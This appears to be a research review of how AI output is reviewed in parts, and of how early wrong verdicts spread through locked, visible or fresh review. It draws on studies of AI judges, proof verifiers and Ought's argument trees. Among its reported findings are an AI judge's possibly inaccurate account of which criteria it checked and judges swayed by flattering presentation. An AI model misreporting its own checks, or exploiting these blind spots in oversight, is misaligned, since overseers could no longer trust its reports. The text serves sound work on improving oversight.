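# How early errors spread when AI output is reviewed in parts and earlier verdicts are kept fixed

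## Reviewing a large output in parts and keeping the verdicts

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that is too large or too hard for a person to check unaided. One of the simplest methods is to have several reviewers, human or AI, each examine one piece, and then combine their findings into a judgement of the whole. Reviewers can save effort by treating earlier findings as settled instead of checking them again. But if an early finding is wrong, every later check that relies on it starts from a false premise, and even a careful reviewer may have no way to notice.

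Reviewers divide an output mostly because it is too large to review whole. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes corporate codebases that span many repositories, with tests too slow to run in full on every change. At that scale, neither the coding agent nor its reviewer inspects the whole system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect a similar problem with AI-written safety research, because a safety assessment could draw on much more evidence than human researchers would produce. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) found in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* that an AI judge's agreement with experts tends to fall as a single call has to return more verdicts, so handing everything to one judge doesn't solve the problem.

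The non-profit Ought studied this idea before today's AI agents existed. It used the name factored cognition, which means breaking a hard piece of reasoning into small tasks that people can do without knowing the whole problem. *AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 summary of a course on AI safety, gives book summaries as an example. An OpenAI model summarised a book piece by piece and then summarised the summaries, and a human judge could assess the result by reading the chapter summaries instead of the book. The judge relies on chapter summaries that she has not checked, so if one of them leaves out a murder, a book summary that also leaves it out will look faithful.

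A *local check* is a review of one part of an output, made with limited context. Its result is a *verdict*, usually accept or reject. A verdict is wrong if it accepts a faulty part (a *false acceptance*) or rejects a sound one (a *false rejection*).

*Overlap* is material that falls within two or more local checks. Reviewers want some of it because faults can occur where parts join. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, found such faults in the output of a system of AI agents that proves mathematical theorems piece by piece. They warn that correct pieces can add up to an incorrect manuscript, with the errors "at the seams". In one case, the write-up garbled a key lemma although the verified facts supporting it were sound.

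A *dependency graph* is a diagram of which parts or verdicts depend on which others. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw one for a chain of mathematical reasoning. Each statement is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to every conclusion drawn directly from it. The arrows must not form a loop, because a statement in a loop would help to support itself. A reviewer can therefore always put the statements in an order where each comes after the ones it depends on, and often there are several such orders. Dependency is different from overlap, since two checks may cover the same paragraph without either verdict depending on the other, and a reviewer's verdict may depend on another verdict about material that the reviewer never reads.

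### Locked, visible and fresh verdicts

Whoever designs the review must decide in advance what a new reviewer does with a part's existing verdict.

A *locked verdict* is an earlier verdict that later checks must treat as true. The clearest published example is a prompt that Fang and colleagues wrote for solutions in ordinary prose. An AI judge reviews the solution one paragraph at a time. It receives the earlier paragraphs under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps" and judges only the current one. Formally, a step counts as correct if the judge accepts it and every step it depends on has already passed. The review usually stops at the first rejection, so the earlier steps the judge receives have all passed, and the procedure doesn't provide for rechecking them.

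Locking verdicts reduces the number of judgements a review needs. Suppose an output has *n* parts in a row, and each check covers *w* neighbouring parts and starts one part after the previous check, which makes *n* − *w* + 1 checks. If every check judges all of its parts, the review takes *w*(*n* − *w* + 1) judgements. If each part keeps its first verdict, the review takes only *n*. For 100 parts and checks five parts wide, that is 480 judgements without locking and 100 with it. Locking can also reduce reading, because a reviewer who may not question a result can read its conclusion and skip the argument for it.

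In exchange, each acceptance has to be very reliable. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that solves a problem step by step, keeps the first result that passes a check at each step, and tries again after a rejection. Their hypothetical example has 100 steps, at most 12 attempts per step, and a check that rejects half of all attempts. The expected total is fewer than 200 attempts. They also assume that an accepted result is wrong at most once in 5,000 times if everything before it is right. The probability that all 100 kept results are correct is then above 95 percent. If the error rate is instead one in 100, the same formula guarantees a probability of only about 36 percent. Allowing more attempts per step makes the system less likely to get stuck, but an accepted result is just as likely to be wrong.

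A *visible verdict* is an earlier verdict shown to a later judge, who is free to disagree with it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which looks for claims in an AI answer that the source documents do not support. A local judge first labels each claim against separate chunks of the documents. When the local judge finds a strong signal in a chunk, a global judge receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but has to read the full text and extract the evidence again before choosing a label. The hint reduces searching but may make the second opinion less independent, since Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that many AI judges drift towards an earlier score they are shown.

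A *fresh verdict* is one that a judge reaches without seeing any earlier verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) combines fresh verdicts with heavy overlap between the pieces reviewed. A model splits a solution in two and keeps splitting the pieces until it reaches a set depth or a piece is too small to divide. An AI reviewer looks for errors in every piece, including the whole solution and all the intermediate pieces, and the system pools the findings. After three rounds of splitting, a sentence in one of the smallest pieces has been inspected four times, and no inspection relied on the result of another.

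Fresh verdicts require the most judgements, but the checks can all run at the same time, whereas a check that relies on a locked verdict has to wait for it. Fresh verdicts also create more chances for false rejection. If one rejection is enough to reject a claim, a true claim has to pass every local check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) weighs this drawback against the better odds of catching a false claim. If each judgement has an independent one in twenty chance of wrongly rejecting a sound part, a sound output passes five judgements 77 percent of the time and eight judgements only 66 percent of the time.

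### A fault in the first of five parts

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives an AI agent 10,000 patient records and asks whether a new booking system has shortened waiting times. The agent delivers its work in five parts, each depending on the one before, and four local checks each cover two adjacent parts.

| Part | Content | Checks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Data-cleaning step: a script that removes unusable records | A-B |
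| B | Analysis: average waits before and after the change | A-B, B-C |
| C | Figure: a chart of those averages, with the number of patients in the caption | B-C, C-D |
| D | Headline claim: waits fell by a fifth | C-D, D-E |
| E | Recommendation: extend the system to every clinic | D-E |

The fault is in A. The script drops the tenth of the rows that have no appointment date, as if they were corrupt, but a blank date means the patient is still waiting. Nearly all of these patients joined the queue after the new system came in, so dropping them removes the longest recent waits. The improvement disappears when the rows are restored.

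In the first case, verdicts are locked. The reviewer of A-B reads the script, mistakes the deletion for routine tidying and accepts A. The reviewer also accepts B, because the analysis correctly averages the rows it receives. B is now settled, so the reviewer of B-C only checks whether the chart plots B's numbers, and accepts C because it does. This reviewer may well notice that the caption counts 9,000 patients where the hospital supplied 10,000, but the count comes from B, which is locked. The reviewer of C-D accepts the claim because it matches the accepted chart, and the reviewer of D-E accepts the recommendation because it is reasonable if waits fell. All five parts are accepted. Only the first reviewer made a mistake, and the other three correctly answered the questions they were given, but the hospital extends the system because of a false claim.

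B is hard to judge because its code is right but its numbers are wrong. A reviewer could record a *conditional verdict*, which says that a step is correct if the steps it depends on are correct. A reviewer who passes B this way makes no claim about A and records that all later steps depend on the cleaning script.

The same review with fresh verdicts takes eight judgements. If the reviewer of A-B makes the same mistake, the reviewer of B-C still has to judge B without knowing that anyone has passed it, and the thousand missing patients are a good reason to reject it. The reviewer of C-D can spot the same gap from the caption. The reviewer of D-E sees only a sentence and a recommendation, neither of which mentions the row count, and will probably accept both.

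So there are two more chances to catch the fault, but neither is certain to succeed. Only the first reviewer reads the script, because A falls within a single check. Rejecting B would therefore reveal only the symptom, and someone would still have to trace the cause. The process would also need a rule for a part that one reviewer accepted and another rejected. If verdicts were visible, the reviewer of B-C could still reject B, but would know that a colleague had accepted it.

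### Where systems already reuse verdicts

Verdicts often persist because a system stores them and a later stage reads them. Kapetanovic and colleagues list the common ways this happens: a label from one stage of a pipeline becomes input to the next, a revised draft returns to the judge with its old score attached, or a model rereads its own earlier self-evaluation. If the later judge may disagree, these are visible verdicts. A later stage that uses a label with no step for disputing it has in effect locked that label, whether or not anyone intended this.

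Revision loops can keep old verdicts without this effect. In the coding systems that Jarmak describes, a verdict is immutable, but it applies only to one exact version of the work, along with the version of the checker and the environment in which it ran. When an agent corrects a failed candidate, the result is a new candidate and needs its own verdict. The old verdict remains as a record of what happened, and this becomes locking only when later checks have to build on that record.

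Reuse goes furthest in mathematics, where each proof builds on accepted lemmas. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that breaks a theorem into lemmas, keeps them in a dependency graph and reuses a proved lemma wherever the same statement comes up again. The system accepts a proof if it compiles in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Few verdicts are safer to keep fixed, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that also works in Lean. It accepts a split of a claim into smaller ones only after Lean has verified that the smaller claims, taken as assumptions, imply the larger one. This verdict is conditional but proved, so several agents can work on independent claims at once. The system then rechecks each finished branch before using it.

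The Danus system has no such compiler and relies on an AI verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Liu, Gao and colleagues report one case with 3,157 accepted facts in chains up to 54 deep. The final theorem rested on 664 of them. A new instance of the verifier judges each submission and can trace the submission's citations back through the graph, but it assumes published references are correct. In another case, a reference contained an erroneous definition, and the error carried over into a step of the proof. Human experts found it when they examined the manuscript, and the repair revoked 23 facts. Revocation removes a wrong fact and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. It is a crude form of *reopening*, which means judging a settled verdict again and revising whatever rested on it.

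Danus also resembles the hospital review with locked verdicts. When a finished manuscript is too long for the verifier to read in one pass, the system splits it into self-contained parts, each of which includes the results it needs as established statements.

### What experiments have and have not tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test the whole scheme, with overlapping parts, locked verdicts and varied order together. To do so, researchers could plant known faults in large outputs, cut the outputs into overlapping parts, send the same parts through locked, visible and fresh review in several orders, and count the faults that survive. The existing evidence comes from tests of single components. In another such test, *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models grade batches of 25 unrelated items in one prompt, so that a model wrote each verdict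 with its own earlier ones in view.

| Study | Component tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Locked verdicts, in dependency order | Fresh verdicts for comparison, repeated judging of overlap, varied order |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Splitting, with fresh verdicts | Overlap, locking |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Visible verdicts | Locking, parts that rest on each other |
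| Xie and Alanwar | Visible verdicts, varied order | Locking, parts that rest on each other |

Even for a single component, the studies match this kind of review only loosely. Fang and colleagues compared their method with one-pass review of the whole solution and with another step-by-step method, so their results cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of locking. Akinwande and colleagues divided the list of questions but gave every judge the complete submission, whereas a reviewer in the hospital case reads only two of the five parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a mathematical treatment of locked results, but note that their experiments do not directly test its guarantees.

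Effects measured one at a time may also not add up when combined. The fresh review of the hospital report works only if the second reviewer is likely to notice what the first one missed. If both are copies of one model, they may miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry about AI-written research, because shared weights and training data could make AI errors more correlated than those of human researchers.

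## What happens when the parts are judged independently

Splitting a review into parts can affect its accuracy even when no earlier verdicts are kept. A reviewer who sees only one part of an output may lack a fact that appears in another part, but may also do better than someone who reads everything, because there is less to keep track of. Measuring the harm caused by fixed verdicts therefore requires first knowing how well reviewers judge the parts independently.

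A designer can divide the questions, so that each judge reads the whole output but gives fewer verdicts, or divide the output, so that each judge reads only part of it. The hospital review did both at once, but the best-controlled evidence is only about dividing the questions.

### Fewer questions per judge

Akinwande and colleagues use the term "sharding" for dividing up the questions. Their main data came from PaperBench, where experts had used long checklists to grade attempts to reproduce published AI research. An AI judge decided whether each attempt met each criterion, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the experts' grades.

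In the simplest arm of the experiment, the judge model returned every verdict in one call. In the sharded arm, separate calls to the same model each received the whole submission and returned verdicts on their own share of the criteria. Many calls use more computation than one, so the sharded arm might outperform the simplest arm only because of the extra computation. The researchers therefore added a full-budget arm, which also used a single call but gave the model more room to write and told it to work through the criteria one at a time.

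They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. If *p* is the share of criteria on which judge and expert agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by handing out their verdicts at random, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the expert each accept 60 percent of the criteria, random grading at those rates would match on 52 percent of them (36 percent accepted by both and 16 percent rejected by both). Actual agreement on 81 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.60, and agreement on 90 percent gives 0.79. By comparison, *PRBench* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.589 between two human experts who graded AI answers by checklist. Kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable, because chance agreement, *c*, depends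 on how often the graders accept.

| Material and judge | One call | One call, full budget | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal work, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.435 to 0.467 |

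The first row shows the main result. On one submission with 116 criteria, sharding the checklist into one criterion per call brought the judge much closer to the experts, while giving the single call the extra budget did not help. The gap was smaller with shorter lists drawn from the same checklist. At eight criteria, the full-budget single call scored 0.708 and the sharded judge scored 0.748.

There are two reasons to be careful with this row. The budgets match less closely than the design suggests, because the full-budget call could write at most 8,000 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text), while each of the 116 separate calls could write 1,500. The judge may not have used the extra room in the separate calls. The result also comes from only one submission. When Akinwande and colleagues repeated the test on another, with 174 criteria and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 as judge, sharding again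 did better, but even the sharded judge barely agreed with the experts (kappa 0.165).

The legal test used 13 tasks in which lawyers had graded work based on real contracts, some of them very long. Opus 4.8's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.672 when it judged four criteria per call to 0.538 when it judged twenty. At full load, splitting the criteria into groups of four beat the full-budget call by 0.027 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.052), a statistically significant but very small gain.

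In the clinical test, judges answered 22 standard questions about the risk of bias in a medical trial. Sharding helped Haiku 4.5, the weakest judge. It did not help the stronger judges at any group size, and in a separate comparison Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with sharding than with the full-budget call. Akinwande and colleagues take this as a sign that each judge can handle only a limited number of questions at once. On their account, 22 questions are too many for Haiku, so a shorter list helps, but Sonnet and Opus could already handle the full list.

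They put the idea into a formula. Let a call return *n* verdicts with a total budget *b*. The probability that the judge flags a given fault is

ρ × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*),

where ρ is the probability that the evidence could expose the fault at all, *g* rises with the budget per verdict, and *h* stays near 1 until *n* reaches the judge's capacity and then falls. Extra budget raises *g* but can't repair *h*. Only a shorter list can do that. On a synthetic test, in which Haiku 4.5 checked multiplications, the product of the two factors explained 91 percent of the variation in agreement. That is a good fit to arithmetic with one weak judge, which is some way from showing that attention works like this in general.

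Part of the explanation may be that overloaded judges skip items. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 which criteria it had checked. On the list of 174, it reported checking 16 percent, and it wrongly rejected 74 percent of the criteria that the experts considered met. It made almost no false acceptances. But on the submission behind the main result, the same judge reported checking every criterion and still wrongly rejected 29 percent of those that were met. Either skipping doesn't fully explain the wrong rejections, or the judge's reports of what it checked are unreliable.

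A form to fill in might be enough if skipping were the only problem. Akinwande and colleagues tried a table in which the judge had to write a supporting quotation beside every verdict, all in a single call. On the legal tasks, which had a moderate number of criteria, the table matched sharding (0.614 against 0.611, with Sonnet as judge). On the list of 116 criteria, it scored 0.570 with Opus, below the 0.743 that Opus reached in groups of four. The table seems to be a single-call substitute for sharding when the list is short.

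Sharding can also substitute for a better model. On the replication task, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with a divided list, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 with the whole list in one call. Opus matched Sonnet when it had the full budget. A flattering presentation of the same work also swayed overloaded judges more easily, and shorter lists reduced this weakness but did not remove it.

### Where a shorter list gains nothing

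If the capacity account is right, sharding should not help with questions that a judge finds easy. In a test of this prediction on short biographies, the judge had the person's Wikipedia article and had to say whether it supported each fact. Every kappa fell between 0.62 and 0.71, whether the judge was given ten or thirty facts per call, and whether it made one call or several.

Sharding made the judge worse at reviewing computer code. A single judge reviewed up to 64 separate patches in one call. The measure was AUC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen faulty patch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. On 64 patches, the single judge scored 0.833 and the sharded judge 0.757. The single judge's score had also risen as the number of patches grew. Seeing many patches together may have given it a better sense of what a normal one looks like, but the experiment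 doesn't test that.

Splitting may also matter little for short checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with cheaper classifiers on 5,003 verdicts. They ran the language models both with a separate call per criterion and with the whole checklist in a single call, and their main conclusions held either way. Their checklists averaged only about five criteria, which any of these judges should be able to handle. The evidence about splitting is indirect, because they were studying whether the classifiers could replace the language models.

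The gain from dividing the questions therefore depends on the judge and the checklist. For any fixed checklist, the gain will probably shrink as judges improve. But outputs are growing too, and a checklist for a large codebase could easily be more than the next model can handle.

### How small the pieces should be

On the replication task, Sonnet 4.6 did better judging criteria in groups of 32 than judging them one at a time or all at once. Its kappa was 0.86 with groups of 32, 0.73 with one criterion per call, and 0.70 with the whole list. Groups of 32 also used about one twenty-third as much input text as single criteria, because each call has to include the whole submission.

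The exact figure of 32 deserves little weight, because the same judge scored 0.55 with the whole list in another run on this submission, so two runs can differ by more than the gap between 0.86 and 0.73. Grouping certainly reduces the amount of text, which would justify moderate groups even if the accuracy were equal. A likely reason for the better accuracy is that related criteria clarify each other. A judge who sees only "the script logs the result" may not know which result it refers to.

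Splitting a single criterion into smaller checks usually lowered agreement. In one set of tests, a model broke each criterion into two to four checks, separate calls answered them, and a last call combined the answers. This raised kappa from 0.74 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.6 on the main submission, but lowered it in most other combinations of task and judge, including by 0.15 for Opus 4.8 on the legal work and by 0.17 for Sonnet on the clinical trials. On the clinical questions, the smaller checks made judges less likely to answer that the report gave no information, which was often the right answer.

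Some of that loss may not come from splitting. The last call didn't reread the submission, so it had to rely on the smaller verdicts. A method that appears only to divide the work can still involve a little inheritance when the verdicts are combined.

Splitting claims into parts has caused similar trouble in fact-checking. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, by 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When each smaller claim came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, the gain vanished, and on another dataset the score fell by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered performance on claims about numbers. Some of the sub-questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning followed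 them off topic.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, splitting a task is worthwhile as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They doubt that this condition always holds in research, where one subtask may be to decide how much weight an experiment deserves. Experts can disagree about that even when the question is narrow, and a wrong answer can invalidate any conclusion that cites the experiment.

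The same tension between focus and context appears when a judge reviews a plan before an AI agent carries it out. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) varied how many planned actions a judge reviewed at once, from one to eight. All six judges were best at telling faulty plans from sound ones when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. When they reviewed more, they rejected more plans of both kinds. One judge rejected 94 percent of a retail assistant's sound plans when it reviewed eight actions at once.

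Many of the judge's false rejections came from missing information. The judge had to decide whether to approve the eighth action without seeing what the first seven would return, such as the contents of a customer's order. Once it could see those results, its false rejections fell from 94 to 29 percent. So the length of the stretch of actions was only part of the problem. A reviewer can handle a longer piece if she also gets the facts it relies on, and a short piece without them may be just as hard to judge.

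### Giving each judge less to read

When a designer splits the work itself into parts, someone has to decide what each reviewer needs from the rest of it. This is easiest to try in mathematics, because a proof can state exactly what each step relies on.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks. Each block states its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A judge then sees one block, along with the premises and conclusions of any blocks it cites, and decides whether its argument works if the cited blocks are correct. Each verdict is therefore conditional, and the checks can run in parallel. A final model call decides which of the reported errors matter.

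One example shows how much a local check can catch. An early lemma in a faulty proof established that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. A later block cited the lemma as if it said that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains numbers of both signs. The judge caught the error by comparing the lemma's conclusion with how the later block used it, and did not need to read the lemma's proof.

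The researchers compared this method with a judge that read the whole proof. They ran each method up to eight times and counted an error if any run reported it. On 200 competition proofs written by AI models, both found about 90 percent of the faulty steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the block method found clearly more of the errors. This fits their argument that if every block is short and cites few others, a longer proof needs more checks but not longer ones.

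The method moves some of the risk to the rewriting. A model that tidies a proof may fill a gap unnoticed, and the judges will then approve an argument that the original author never made. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects differences, but a model does that comparison too. The method would also be harder to apply to the hospital report, because an AI agent that had misread what a blank appointment date meant would be unlikely to list that misreading among the premises.

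A less drastic approach is to check the whole first and then progressively smaller parts. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. The process stops and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. The first check catches the obvious mistakes with little compute, and only proofs that pass it get a closer reading.

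On 300 graded competition solutions, with GPT-5-mini as judge, this strict rule raised the share of faulty proofs that the system caught from about 68 to 84 percent. As one would expect, it also lowered the share of correct proofs that the system accepted, from 92 to 86 percent.

Some of those apparent false rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had marked correct. In ten of them the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and in another six it had found a minor one. For the weaker model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the objection was nonsense in 18 of 20 such cases, so the reliability of rejecting a proof over any single objection depends on the model that judges it.

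*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* deals with this by separating the search for errors from the decision about them. Searchers go through a solution at several levels of detail, as described earlier, and each sees the full solution as well as the piece to focus on. A second judge then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

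Judging whether a specific proposed error is real, such as a division by zero on line 40, is easier than judging whether a long argument contains any error. On a set of research-level proofs, the model gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors.

The system aims to reject as many faulty solutions as possible while losing few correct ones. The researchers compared it with 16 independent votes on the whole solution by the same model. When each method could wrongly reject at most 5 percent of correct solutions, the two-stage system rejected 70 percent of the faulty ones on one set of competition problems, compared with 38 percent for voting. On the research-level set, the figures were 58 and 36 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off for rejection on the same solutions they used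 for the test. They did this for both methods, so the comparison is less affected than the absolute figures.

Splitting solutions more finely stopped helping fairly soon. Most of the gain came by the second round, when each piece was about a quarter of the solution. The result for groups of criteria was similar, but the reasons may differ, because many of the shorter solutions could not be split any further.

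The second stage also improved Barkallah's block method. On the competition proofs, with gpt-oss-120b as judge and no false rejections allowed, votes from the block method couldn't reject any faulty solutions, because some correct solution always drew as many objections as the faulty ones. When the second judge checked each objection against the full solution, the system rejected 93 percent of the faulty solutions. Narrow checks seem to be good at finding possible errors, and a judge that sees the whole solution seems better able to tell which of them are real.

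### Ought's argument trees

In January 2020, Ought published an experiment in which each human judge saw a single step of an argument, but not the rest of the argument or the text it was about.

The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert wrote a claim about a review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version (depth 2), a few smaller claims supported the main one, and quotations from the review supported each smaller claim. A second expert added quotations that weakened the argument. Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments on them and their simpler versions.

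Judges at the top of the tree estimated the probability that the main claim was true if all the smaller claims were true, and judges lower down estimated the probability that a smaller claim was true given the quotations. At least four people judged each step. If their combined judgment on any step fell below a pass mark, the whole tree failed.

The judges had little information without the arguments. When they saw only the main claim, they guessed correctly for 20 of the original 51 claims. With the depth 2 trees and the best settings, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, so its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91. Its recall (the share of true claims that it accepted) was only 0.42, because it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

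After seeing the data, Ought chose the pass mark and the percentile it used to combine several people's judgments on a step, and it disclosed this. The 50th percentile is the middle judgment, and the 1st is practically the lowest.

| Percentile of judgments | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
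| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the middle judgment and a pass mark of 75 percent, the method was barely better than rejecting everything. The settings that worked relied on the most doubtful judge at each step, but failed the step only if that judge's doubt was strong. Huang and colleagues later built their system on a similar principle. With only 49 trees, a few changed verdicts would change every number in the table, and a new set of trees might favour other settings.

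Recall is low partly because, as usually happens when one rejection is enough to fail the whole, each extra step adds a chance of wrongly failing it. The depth 2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If sound steps fail independently, judges who pass each one about 81 percent of the time would produce a recall of 0.42. That rate isn't terrible for a person who has seen two or three sentences of a review.

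To find out why judgments went wrong, Ought examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50 percent. These settings produced nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections, so these are not the errors reflected in the precision of 0.91.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this information was scattered through the text. The second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no short quotation said that the characters weren't at school.

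Eight of the nine also contained steps that were too complicated. One argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. Its smaller claims were that the reviewer noticed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Each claim sounded reasonable, and together they seemed to support the conclusion, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The judges had to notice a small gap between the claims, which is as hard as many of the tasks that splitting was supposed to make easier.

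The false rejections had more to do with how the experts built the trees. The experts' mistakes, such as making a smaller claim more specific than it needed to be, contributed substantially to eight of the twelve. In six cases the evidence was real but indirect. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem inventive without using the word "inventive", and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage.

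The most useful comparison would have been between depth 2 and depth 1. In depth 1 trees, quotations supported the main claim directly, so a judge had to assess one larger step. If splitting makes judgment easier, the deeper trees should score higher. At its best settings, depth 1 reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, slightly below depth 2, but Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. Some depth 2 judges also had more text to read, which would have favoured the deeper trees. In addition, Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees.

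The experiment showed that people who see only one step can sometimes find the bad step, but it did not show whether smaller steps help. Later studies with AI judges answer that question better, though mostly for judges who could still see the whole work.

Ought's judges worked separately, and none had to continue from another's answer. A relay experiment with programmers in late 2018 had tried the opposite. Each volunteer spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. Many problems had only a few turns, so the low count is weak evidence about relays in general. The longest chain passed through 41 people, who made real progress, but one line of their code was wrong. The volunteers had too little time to find the error in an unfamiliar program,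 and it was still there when the last of them stopped.

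## How an early error spreads through later verdicts

A reviewer who accepts a step may mean that it is true, or only that it follows from earlier steps. The difference matters when an earlier step is false, because a later step can follow from it and still be false.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algebra. A problem states that *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. An AI model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out to get 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 instead of 5*x* = 9*x* − 21, and concludes that *x* = 5. The right answer is 14, but the last step is valid because *x* = 5 solves the equation above it. A judge who compares only those two lines will accept the step, and will be right to if accepting it means only that it follows from the previous line.

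*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) requires a verifier to accept a step that validly follows from the problem and the earlier steps, provided those earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step is faulty, the definition permits any answer, so accepting a later step carries no information. This does no harm if the verifier catches the first faulty step, because nobody then needs the later answers. If the verifier misses it, every later acceptance depends on the false assumption that the earlier steps are correct.

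A verdict may hold only under a certain condition, but once locked it is usually recorded just as "accept", without the condition. In the hospital review, B's averages were right for the rows the script produced, but the next reviewer learns only that B has passed, so a claim about arithmetic is now treated as a claim about waiting times.

A reviewer knows only that a step's premises passed an earlier review, and they may still be wrong. So even if the step is correct whenever its premises are, the reviewer can't conclude that the step is correct. This weakens one possible defense of keeping earlier verdicts fixed, which assumes that the premises are correct.

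### Steps that inherit an error

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a step like *x* = 5 an *accumulation error* because it is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise. A mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation, is a *native error*. A step counts as correct only if its premises are correct too, so every step downstream of a wrong one in the dependency graph also counts as wrong.

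They tested whether AI judges could recognise both kinds of error in solutions to maths word problems. A small model wrote the solutions, and a stronger one, OpenAI's o1-preview, labelled every step and its premises. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with five of the error labels and four of the premise labels.

In the full-context arm, the judge read the question and all the steps so far, then classified the current step. In the premise arm, a model first picked out the earlier steps the current one relied on. The judge then checked the step alone for miscalculations, and read it with its premises to check for faulty logic. Afterwards, a program followed the graph of premises to find inherited errors, so the judge didn't have to identify them. If a step had passed but one of its premises had not, the program marked the step as an accumulation error.

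The table gives the percentage of steps that each method classified correctly, in solutions to grade-school problems that had ended in a wrong answer.

| Judge and method | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

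The full-context judges recognised only about one accumulation error in eight. This slightly understates how often they noticed a problem, because they got no credit for noticing an accumulation error but calling it a native one. Still, a low rate is what we would expect if judges accept whatever follows from the line above.

The premise method did much better but still missed about half of the accumulation errors. A likely cause is missed native errors. The program can carry forward only the errors that a judge has found, so when a judge misses one, every step that depends on it may keep its passing verdict. Poor choice of premises doesn't explain the missed errors, since the scores were no higher when the researchers supplied the right premises (55.6 and 41.8 percent).

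This experiment tests conditional verdicts and a way of combining them. It doesn't test locking, because no judge received an earlier verdict.

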